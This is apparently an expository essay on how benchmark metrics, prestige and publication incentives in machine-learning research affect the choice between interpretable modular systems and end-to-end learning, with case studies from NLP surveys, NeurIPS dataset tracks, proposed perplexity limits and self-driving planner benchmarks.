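A design that is easy to check may get no credit for it on a benchmark, and the reason is visible in the formula for a typical score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives it as an average error:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of test examples, xᵢ is one input, yᵢ is the correct answer and f(xᵢ) is the system's answer. The function ℓ measures how far apart the two answers are. The formula uses only the system's answers, so two systems that always give the same answers will get the same score, even if engineers can inspect every step in one and none in the other.

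The average also hides differences between mistakes. Suppose that two systems each take a test with 1,000 examples. One is end-to-end and always gives an answer. The other has a separate checker, which stops the system and calls a person when an answer looks wrong:

| | End-to-end system | System with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 980 | 970 |
| Wrong answers that nobody notices | 20 | 5 |
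| Stops to call a person | 0 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 97% |
| Total cost, if an unnoticed error costs 10 and a stop costs 1 | 200 | 75 |

In this example, a leaderboard that ranks accuracy would put the end-to-end system first, although it does more than twice as much damage. The test ends when the systems have given their answers, so nobody measures how long an engineer takes to find the cause of a mistake and fix it without introducing new ones.

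Researchers often run ablation studies, in which they remove one part of a system and see how the score changes. This rewards them for knowing what each part contributes to the score. In the example above, however, an ablation study based on accuracy might make the checker look harmful, because the system scores lower with it.

The problem is what the organizers choose to measure. They could rank systems by total cost, as in the last row of the table, or include the time needed to repair a known fault. Such benchmarks would be harder to design because people would have to agree on the costs. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarks in a report for the European Commission's research center. One study they cite found few adequate benchmarks for interpretability and almost none for explainability. A researcher who improves those qualities therefore has no widely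 accepted way to prove it.

A high score can also hide a serious flaw. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that was very accurate at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays, but had learned to recognize the chest drains doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% on images without drains. It would therefore have been least useful for untreated patients. A radiologist might have noticed the problem sooner if the model had first had to mark the edge of the lung.

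In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS. The papers mostly justified their work by its performance, its efficiency or its ability to generalize to new data. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Because the study covered only highly cited papers, it can't show whether these priorities helped the papers become influential, since little-cited papers may have had the same ones.

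*Position* argues that reviewers also treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so that a large, elaborate system looks more serious than a small experiment that isolates one cause. Chlipala makes a similar argument about difficulty as a signal, and neither argument comes with a measurement of the effect.

### Who sets the tests, and how well they work

A few prestigious institutions have strongly influenced which benchmarks the field uses. A 2021 study led by Bernard Koch, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that researchers working on most tasks were relying on fewer and fewer datasets, and that the dominant ones came from a handful of elite institutions.

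Prestige may have helped those datasets spread, but convenience would have a similar effect. Once many teams have published scores on one dataset, a new team has to use it to compare its results with theirs. Some benchmarks also become standard by accident. The developers of a successful model may have picked a test for practical reasons, and competitors then have to use it too.

The evidence about status is more direct for dataset work. Several studies in Eriksson and colleagues' review found that machine-learning researchers respect making datasets less than building models. The studies link this low status to poor records of how, when and by whom datasets were made. If the field also undervalues other kinds of checking, similar problems are likely, although this evidence concerns data and not the design of AI systems.

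Competition for high scores can make the scores less reliable. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a popular website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many results raises the score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. A university team that can afford to test only one version gets no such advantage. The real versions probably differed in quality, so part of Meta's gain may have been genuine.

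Models may also have seen the test questions during training. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces. It regularly solved easy problems posted before September 5, 2021, but none of those posted later, which suggests it had memorized the older ones. A study from October 2024 found that the developers of only nine of 30 models had reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests. Another study found that only four of 24 language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to reproduce their results.

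Public benchmarks may favor large learned models over modular designs. A network trained on much of the internet can memorize the answers to a public test, whereas a hand-written planner contains them only if its programmer puts them in. Some of the gains that attracted researchers to learned systems may therefore have been smaller than they looked.

But memorized answers cannot explain most of the progress since then. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has seen major new capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge in its recent models. A model that solves a previously unsolved problem could not have found the solution in its training data. Learned systems have a real advantage, though flawed benchmarks may have exaggerated it in particular comparisons.

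### Limiting models by perplexity

One proposal shows how the choice of measure could affect the choice of method. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits for their models, based partly on a measure called perplexity. Companies would not exceed a limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor what the models do.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2,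 which means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Faisal reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this scale, GPT-4 about 0.91 and more recent models less than 0.8. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI measured this on code it had kept out of the training data. If the figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, where the typical probability would be about 50%. He also expects current methods of checking model safety to become less reliable.

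In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki writes that modern AI may look like older software, with many techniques for many purposes. He says these techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", training a model to predict large amounts of data. Perplexity measures progress in that process, not how well engineers can inspect the rest of the system. Adding an independent checker to a model would leave its perplexity unchanged.

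Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want companies to have safeguards in place before each step up.

One practical problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models' perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with values of −ln(p) that add up to 80 for each. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the first model scores 0.80, while the second scores 0.64 and would break a limit of 0.7. The companies could avoid this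 by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

A limit based on perplexity could also lead companies to do more reinforcement learning. After a model has learned to predict text, a company can train it further by rewarding it for, say, writing programs that pass a test. This can make the model much better at programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by moving staff and computers to reinforcement learning.

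The measure would then change which methods companies use even if nobody gained prestige from a good score, because companies would look for ways to improve their products within the rules. Besides using reinforcement learning, a company could give its model better search tools or add separate programs to check its answers, neither of which would count toward the limit. The same rule could therefore encourage hybrid systems, if companies found that adding such parts improved their products more cheaply than further training did.

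## What researchers and engineers say about status

In an interview or survey, a researcher may accurately describe which projects her colleagues admire but be wrong about why she chose her own.

### Data work in high-stakes AI

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build AI for hospitals, farms, wildlife reserves and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. The interviews took place between May and July 2020. Of the 53 people, 23 worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa.

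The title of the 2021 paper "'Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work ..." quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. Interviewees said that building models was the way to gain prestige and promotion, because a new model can become a paper that brings citations and helps its author get a job. They said careful work on data is harder to track and brings little reward.

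Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further trouble later. Of the people they interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some models for detecting eye disease learned from clean images and failed on images with specks of dust. Another model predicted where poachers would strike, but the patrollers disputed the locations, and most past attacks were found to be missing from the data. Following the predictions could have left other areas exposed.

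| What set off the problem | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Real conditions differed from the training data | 54.7% |
| Developers knew too little about the subject | 43.4% |
| Developers and the people collecting data had conflicting incentives | 32.1% |
| Organizations documented their data poorly | 20.8% |

The conflicting incentives in the table mostly concern nurses, patrollers and others who had to collect data on top of their normal jobs, often for no extra pay. They have little to do with prestige among AI researchers. Interviewees also blamed deadlines, clients who would not pay for good data, and university courses that use clean, ready-made datasets. The study did not compare these projects with similar ones in which data work had higher status, so it cannot show how many failures higher status would have prevented.

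It does support one part of the critics' argument, that people may neglect work that prevents harm because it brings little recognition. But this neglect does not clearly favor end-to-end learning, because bad data harms an end-to-end system more than a system with hand-written rules.

### A conference makes room for datasets

Sambasivan and colleagues suggested that employers count data work toward promotion and that conferences publish more research on data. NeurIPS opened a separate track for such research in 2021. Vanschoren and Yeung cited the Sambasivan study in the first sentence of *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*. They wrote that NeurIPS had recently accepted fewer than five papers a year focused on new datasets, partly because its reviewing rules were better suited to papers on algorithms.

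The track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174 of them, as Vanschoren and Yeung reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), submissions rose to 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. The track's submissions doubled from 2021 to 2023, while Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an unofficial tally, shows submissions to the conference itself rising by 35%.

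The track also gained formal standing. Its papers have appeared in the main conference proceedings since 2022, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*. In 2024 it accepted 25.3% of submissions, compared with 25.8% in the main track, so it was not obviously easier to get into.

Researchers' effort seems to have followed a change in status here, but other things changed too. The track had its own reviewing rules, which removed a practical obstacle. Some authors may have submitted datasets to NeurIPS that they would otherwise have published elsewhere, which would raise the track's numbers without anyone doing more work on data. The largest recorded jump in submissions, from 2023 to 2024, came when the spread of language models had created a need for new tests. The track probably drew some people into work on data, though submission counts cannot show how many.

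The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track has mostly rewarded data work that produces new tests, rather than work such as spending months cleaning hospital records. In 2025, NeurIPS found that 84% of the track's accepted papers introduced a dataset as part of a benchmark or other evaluation. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed it the Evaluations and Datasets track and said that datasets should serve evaluation instead of being "endpoints in themselves." Papers no longer have to beat an earlier result, and NeurIPS welcomes audits and failed experiments. These changes could give more credit to people who check AI systems, including those who find faults in other teams' work.

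Rules seem to have changed some habits more than prestige did. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examined 232 dataset papers from the first three years of the NeurIPS dataset track. About 65% described limits on how far the data would generalize, compared with 8% of papers in scientific data journals. NeurIPS required authors in the track to submit detailed documentation. In 2025 it offered an optional format for recording biases and collection methods, and few authors used it.

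People disagree about whether dataset work has become more respected. One language researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) said that the field now "valorized" it. An interviewee in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) still called data "a second-class citizen in ML research." The second study was about people trying to make datasets fair, which may be less respected than building a popular benchmark.

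### What language researchers admire and what they do

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, about two thirds of them from universities. The interviewees described a cycle that starts when a new method succeeds. A wave of papers then applies the method to one task after another, in what Gururaja and colleagues call the exploit phase. When the easy gains run out, the explore phase begins, and more people study the method's flaws or look for a different one.

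Most interviewees had a low opinion of exploit work, and many felt the same about "pushing numbers", or raising benchmark scores. But some had done exploit work early in their careers because it was a safe way to get results. It could also bring many citations, and one researcher joked that their most-cited papers were the exploit ones.

The desire for colleagues' respect can therefore discourage work that the desire for citations and publications encourages. Critics who say that prestige steers the field need to specify which kind of prestige they mean. If researchers cared only about the respect of the people in this study, they would do less work that makes popular methods more dominant.

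The interviewees disagreed about the status of building ever larger models. Those who thought it was easy ranked it low. A minority ranked it higher because they thought it took difficult engineering and produced surprising results. This fits Chlipala's idea that difficulty earns credit, though surprising results would impress people in any science.

One interviewee said that researchers who try to break with the current approach get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days." Far more interviewees complained about the quality of reviewing in a fast-growing field, where many reviewers are inexperienced. An unusual paper could get a bad review because it departs from the current approach or because the reviewer is inexperienced, and its author would have trouble telling which.

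Software also affected what researchers worked on. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the main archive of language research cited BERT, a pre-trained language model that anyone could download and adapt. According to one account, shared tools cut the time a new student needed to get started from about six months to a few weeks, an advantage that less common methods lacked.

Python shows that a tool can dominate without being admired. Several mid-career interviewees strongly disliked it, and one called it "a horrible language," but they used it for most of their research because other languages lacked good tools and a community of users. Some researchers may use end-to-end learning for the same reason.

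Everyone in the study had published at least three papers, and most worked in North America. One interviewee described colleagues from linguistics who had left the field because its focus on machine learning alienated them. The study did not include those people, who might have blamed status more.

In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three language researchers interviewed said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the state of the art. Researchers in computer systems and privacy didn't feel this pressure, because their fields judge work by formal proofs and other theoretical guarantees. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that checkable designs can earn prestige where reviewers know how to judge them.

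### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022 that asked natural language processing researchers whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, or about 5% of everyone who had.

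| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Most recent research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

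Respondents' predictions were furthest off on the statement about scaling. Respondents also underestimated how many would agree that some important problems would require explicit representations of language based on linguistic theory, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar. Half agreed, but the average prediction was at least 12 percentage points lower.

Errors like these could keep a fashion going even if few people believed in it. Suppose a doctoral student is choosing between building a translation system that uses explicit grammar and testing a larger model. The grammar paper will go to three reviewers and needs support from at least two. If half the field believes in the approach, and reviewers vote accordingly, the paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. But if she thinks only 35% believe in it, she will estimate its chance at about 28%. If a paper on the larger model has a 40% chance,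 she will choose that one, even though the grammar paper was more likely to be accepted. Her choice also leaves one fewer grammar paper for others to read, and they may take the shortage as a sign that nobody believes in the approach.

Michael and colleagues warn that early-career researchers may avoid topics in this way, but they did not ask whether anyone had. Although 82% of respondents want more research that draws on other sciences, little of it gets done. Another explanation they suggest is that few people know how to get useful results that way. If so, correcting people's beliefs about their colleagues would not solve the problem.

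The sample was also unbalanced. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association, and many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. If skeptics of scaling were more likely to respond, the predictions may have been closer to the whole field's views than they appear in the table.

The statement about scaling was also extreme. A researcher could doubt that larger models would solve *every* important problem and still think these models were the best thing to work on. ChatGPT came out about five months after the survey closed, and the success of large models since then has given researchers a good reason to study them whatever their colleagues think.

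Half of the respondents thought that most work on explainable models was on the wrong track, more than their colleagues expected. They may have disliked the particular methods rather than the goal, but the survey does not show that most respondents privately favor explainable designs.

### Pressure to work on generative AI

More recent surveys have found similar pressure in software engineering, where Henley thinks AI has crowded out research on reliability. Of the researchers surveyed for *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), 58% felt pressure to connect their work to generative AI or collaborate with AI researchers. One wrote that a grant proposal must mention generative AI, because "otherwise, you're irrelevant." Another thought the field had become "a second-class AI community."

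A single survey question asked about pressure to stay relevant, make progress in the field or secure funding. A researcher who needs grants to pay her students and one who wants to impress her colleagues would give the same answer, so the 58% figure doesn't distinguish financial pressure from pressure to gain prestige.

People gave more varied answers when they could raise any problem. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) analyzed open-ended answers from a survey for the ICSE conference. Of the 233 people who described what was not working in their field, 26% mainly discussed peer review and publication, 25% the choice of research topics, and only 12% incentives and metrics. These categories overlap, since reviewers' preferences are also an incentive. Of the 208 people who described their fears for the next generation, 22% mainly mentioned publication pressure and well-being, and 20% mentioned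 changes caused by AI.

### Papers and products inside companies

Publications still help people get jobs at AI companies. In *The Prestige Flywheel*, Peyman Milanfar calls papers at the top conferences the "primary currency" for hiring people with doctorates. This matches Piskala's account of what companies want from research scientists.

What gives researchers status after they are hired is less clear. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 62% of those in industry said their jobs were oriented toward publication. But the survey included only people who had recently published, so the figure is probably too high for company researchers in general. By then, some companies had become more secretive. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees said that research was becoming more open, "except for those tech companies who share nothing."

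When a company keeps its methods secret, outsiders cannot cite them, so its researchers have to earn recognition in other ways, such as by building successful products. Catanzaro's account of his team at Nvidia is consistent with this. If product launches have replaced papers as the main source of status, people who build a safety check may get credit when customers demand it, but little when it only delays a release.

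Promotion data would test this idea better than anecdotes. A company could compare engineers with similar experience and performance ratings, some of whom had worked on a new model and others on the systems that check it. If those who worked on the model were promoted faster, and both kinds of work were equally valuable to the business, status would be a plausible reason.

Llion Jones, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, said in an October 2025 talk reported by VentureBeat that investors' demands and competition between researchers had narrowed the field. He said people working on standard AI problems now have to assume that three or four other groups are doing nearly the same thing, so they rush their papers. Even researchers hired for a million dollars a year may feel they have to prove their worth quickly, and choose easy projects. He recalled that the transformer came out of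 lunchtime conversations at Google, with no pressure from management.

Jones knows AI research well, but he also co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that recruits people by promising research freedom. His main example is the continuous thought machine, a neural network. An employee told him that previous employers would have discouraged the idea, whereas Sakana let the employee spend a week on it. The unusual design later won a spotlight at NeurIPS, one of the field's most prestigious conferences.

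Jones's own explanation is partly about performance. He said transformers are so powerful and flexible that they have stopped people from looking for something better. He was complaining about the lack of variety in neural networks, and more variety would not necessarily make AI systems easier to check.

### Critics with methods of their own

People who prefer a less popular method have a reason to blame fashion for its neglect, because otherwise they would have to admit that it may not work as well. Supporters of the dominant method also have a stake in the explanation, and may attribute its success to merit alone when it came partly from money or good timing.

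In 2017, Yann LeCun defended deep learning against colleagues who compared it to alchemy. But *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and others, warns that "homogeneity kills research" and criticizes the field's concentration on models that generate text one token at a time. The alternatives it recommends include a design that LeCun has promoted for years.

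LeCun's interest in that design does not make the criticism wrong. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the popular models' errors build up over long outputs, a claim other researchers can test. They also recommend combining specialized modules, which is close to what critics of end-to-end learning want. But they attribute the field's concentration on those models to shared tools and benchmarks, and do not mention prestige as a cause.

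Milanfar, who spent about 15 years in university engineering departments before moving to industry, puts more of the blame on prestige. He argues that famous professors attract students who would succeed with almost any adviser, then get credit for the students' success, which attracts more such students. Many of these professors also work for technology companies and can offer access to jobs and unpublished research instead of their time. The students need conference papers, so they choose small experiments that are sure to produce one.

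This is a version of the Matthew effect, and the study of HHMI investigators suggests it is plausible but may be small. Milanfar offers no data on how much time professors spend with students or on what those students later build. He also says universities tolerate this because famous professors bring in donations, and students accept it because they want well-paid jobs. Money would therefore keep much of the system going even if prestige lost some of its appeal.

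A reader who replied to the essay agreed with much of it but defended small experiments, saying that years of minor adjustments to models and training methods had produced spectacular results. The reader also remembered people making the same complaint about speech recognition. Large teams had refined hidden Markov models so thoroughly that even a good new idea could not beat them, though neural networks eventually did.

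## Self-driving cars: both designs on the same task

Researchers can compare modular and end-to-end driving systems by running them on the same simulated street. The classic modular design has stages for perception, prediction, planning and control. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards learning-based planning* that learned networks have replaced hand-written methods for perception and prediction, but that planning has been slower to change. Many studies therefore compare planners, the parts of a system that choose the car's path and speed.

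### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, researchers replay a recording of a human driving and have the planner propose a path at each moment. The car follows the human's route whatever the planner proposes. The usual score is the L2 error, the distance between the planner's path and the human's. If the two are 0.4 meters apart after one second, 0.9 after two and 1.7 after three, the average error is 1 meter.

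This test is easy to run and uses real traffic, but it can penalize good driving. If the human swung around a parked van and the planner would have waited behind it, the planner gets a large error for a safe choice. The test also misses mistakes that build up. A planner that drifts 10 centimeters to the right every second would be a meter off course after ten seconds on a real road, but it looks accurate in open loop because the recording keeps putting the car back in its lane.

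In a closed-loop test, the planner controls a simulated car, and each new decision starts from where the last one left the car. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the planner's car.

Karnchanachari and colleagues based the nuPlan benchmark on 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. It scores each closed-loop drive in two steps. The first step takes a weighted average of the car's scores for staying clear of possible collisions (weight 5), making progress (5), obeying the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A car that makes 80% of the expected progress and brakes too sharply for comfort, but is otherwise perfect, gets (5 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 16, or about 81 out of 100. The second step cuts the score to zero if the car leaves the road or causes a crash with another vehicle.

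### UniAD, an end-to-end system with modules

In 2023, UniAD won the best paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. SenseTime (2023), a company whose researchers worked on UniAD, announced the win. CVPR received more than 9,000 submissions that year and named 12 candidates for the award (CVPR, *Insights into Top Paper Nominee, "Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving"*, 2023).

UniAD, described in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), keeps most of the stages of the classic design. It first combines the images from several cameras into a view from above. One module then detects and tracks other road users, and another marks the lanes and the drivable road. A third forecasts where everyone will go, and a fourth predicts which patches of ground they will occupy. The planner uses these results to choose a path.

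The difference is in the training. Hu and colleagues trained the tracking and mapping modules first, then trained all the modules together, so an error in the final path also adjusted the earlier modules. The modules pass each other learned lists of numbers, which can carry more information than a labeled box, but engineers can still read what each module detected or predicted.

The modules also improved planning. In open-loop tests, a version trained only to plan had an average collision rate of 0.77%, compared with 0.43% for the full system. Hu and colleagues describe going straight from sensors to a path as "inadequate in safety guarantee and interpretability".

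UniAD even has a hand-written last step, which moves the planned path away from ground that other road users will probably occupy. Adding this step cut the collision rate over the first second from 0.30% to 0.13%. But the L2 error, the standard measure, rose from 0.44 to 0.54 meters because the safer paths were less like the human driver's.

The field's prestige therefore went to a system with checkable parts. A separate concern is how well the tests behind the award measured driving.

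### Good scores without cameras

UniAD's planning results came from nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 short recorded scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the same data without camera images. Its inputs were the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn or go straight. Its average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of the best camera-based system they compared it with.

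Zhai and colleagues called their network "an impractical toy" because no car can drive safely without detecting what is around it. They also found a fault in the collision score, which divided the ground into squares half a meter wide, so a car that passed close to an object could count as hitting it. The score counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although none of those drivers had hit anything.

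Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found out why such a simple network could do so well. The human was driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so a planner could do well by assuming that the car would carry on as before. They then added a measure of how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road:

| Planner | Average L2 error | Collision rate | Paths crossing the road's edge |
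|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD as released | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD with the car's own motion also given to its planner | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

UniAD's cameras helped it stay on the road, but this barely affected its scores on the two older measures. Li and colleagues replaced the camera images of another end-to-end system, VAD, with blank ones, and it planned almost as well. When they told it the car was moving at 100 meters per second, it planned wildly unrealistic paths.

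The evidence that made end-to-end planning look successful has a serious weakness. A researcher could lower the L2 error by making better use of the car's speed, then credit the gain to a new way of processing images.

### An old rule against learned planners

Closed-loop tests were even less kind to learned planners. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared several of them on nuPlan with the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule more than twenty years old for following the car in front. It sets the car's acceleration with one formula:

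a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the car in front, and s\* is the gap it should keep. The exponent δ controls how the car eases off as it nears its target speed. Suppose a is 1 meter per second squared, δ is 4, v is 10 meters per second, v₀ is 15 meters per second, and s\* is 15 meters. If the gap is 30 meters, the formula gives about 0.55 meters per second squared, so the car speeds up gently. If the gap is 10 meters, it gives about −1.45 meters per second squared, so the car brakes.

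An engineer can check this rule with a pocket calculator, and it beat every learned planner in the closed-loop comparison:

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
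| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned part | 84 | 92 |

Dauner and colleagues extended the old rule to build PDM-Closed, which generates 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It then simulates each path, scores it for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even that path would lead to a crash within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

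The open-loop ranking was almost the reverse. To do well on both tests, PDM-Hybrid used the rules for the first two seconds of the path and a small network to adjust the rest. An early version beat 24 other entries in the 2023 nuPlan competition.

Most work on learned planners had compared them only with one another. According to Dauner and colleagues, papers often justified learned planners by saying that rules work poorly in unfamiliar situations, but researchers had tested this only on simpler benchmarks. Readers of those papers could easily have concluded that rule-based planning was obsolete.

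The comparison somewhat favored the rules. The simulator gave each planner a detailed map and the exact position of every object, whereas a real car's perception is imperfect. PDM-Closed also chose its paths with a formula very similar to the benchmark's own scoring. The result shows that simple rules planned well under these conditions, but it doesn't show that a complete rule-based car would have driven better than a learned one.

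### Mosaic and the return of learned planners

Learned planners have improved greatly since then. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, collected scores on the same nuPlan test and on interPlan, which has harder situations such as crashed cars and jaywalkers:

| Planner | Type | nuPlan, with traffic that reacts | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77.3 | 31.2 |
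| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | 93.8 | not reported |
| FlowDrive with added rules | Hybrid | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation, without using any of nuPlan's recordings. It now does better than the best rule-based planner in the table. So researchers may have been reasonable to keep working on learned planners in 2023, even though the old rule did better at the time.

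Mosaic, which has the highest scores, combines the hybrid version of FlowDrive with PDM-Closed. Each proposes a path several times a second. A separate checker rejects any path that it predicts will cause a crash within two seconds, and a scoring formula picks the best remaining path. If the checker rejects both, the car brakes hard. Engineers can look up which planner's path the car was using at any moment and why.

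Le Large and colleagues also measured the checker's effect. Across 1,118 simulated drives, Mosaic caused 40 collisions without the checker and 16 with it. Its overall score rose from 92.8 to 94.2, so the car did not become safer by doing less. This is unusually good evidence for the safety part of the critics' argument, because the planners, roads and traffic stayed the same.

Each planner caused 25 collisions when using its own built-in safety check, which worked only at low speeds. Under Mosaic's checker, PDM-Closed alone caused 17 and FlowDrive alone caused 15. Part of this reduction came from Mosaic's emergency stop, which braked about twice as hard as the original. Using the two planners together did not prevent any more collisions, but raised the driving score.

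The checker's task was easy in one way, because the simulator gave it the exact position of everything. The checker also assumed that other road users would keep a constant speed. If a checker in a real car shares a faulty perception system with the planner, the same error could lead the planner to propose a dangerous path and the checker to approve it.

### Textbook planners on UniAD's perception

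In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, the engineer Andreas Look (2026) tested hand-written planners with imperfect information. Look kept UniAD's perception and prediction modules and replaced only its planner, so the hand-written and learned planners used the same detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, including their errors.

Look built sixteen planners by combining four ways to find a route with four ways to decide how the car moves along it. One route finder, hybrid A\*, searches for a series of short arcs that the car can physically drive without touching an obstacle. One movement method then calculates the steering and speed for the next three seconds, balancing comfort and progress against the risk of a crash.

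The planners drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that creates realistic camera images from recordings of real streets. It adds cars that stand still, cross the road or drive at the test car. The score is the share of the route completed times an average for safety and comfort, so a car that finishes 60% of its route with an average of 0.7 gets 42 out of 100.

UniAD's own planner scored 32.0, and nine of the sixteen textbook planners did better. The best, which combined the two methods described above, scored 41.8. Picking the best of sixteen tends to exaggerate a result, but luck could explain less than 3 points of the 9.8-point gain, and the second-best planner scored 41.0.

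The improvement depended on what the other car was doing:

| Added car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Driving the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

In one scene, a car is stopped 20 meters ahead. UniAD's perception module detects the car, but its planner keeps going and hits it after four seconds. The textbook planner treats the detected car as an obstacle and drives around it. The textbook planner loses this advantage when another car steers toward it, because it relies on UniAD's forecasts, which do not predict the turn.

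The experiment also illustrates why engineers value separate modules. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not identify which module was at fault. Engineers could not run this test on a network that maps camera images directly to steering, because it has no separate planner to replace.

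UniAD was about three years old by then, and newer learned systems are better. WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, higher than every textbook planner. HUGSIM also does not penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which may help a planner that swerves around obstacles. The result is therefore a fair criticism of UniAD's planner but weak evidence against end-to-end learning in general.

Look writes that textbook planners still rarely appear as baselines in this research, three years after Dauner and colleagues made a similar complaint.

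### What Waymo builds

Waymo started as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and used many specialized modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. It has since merged them into a few large learned models. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called the old approach "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale.

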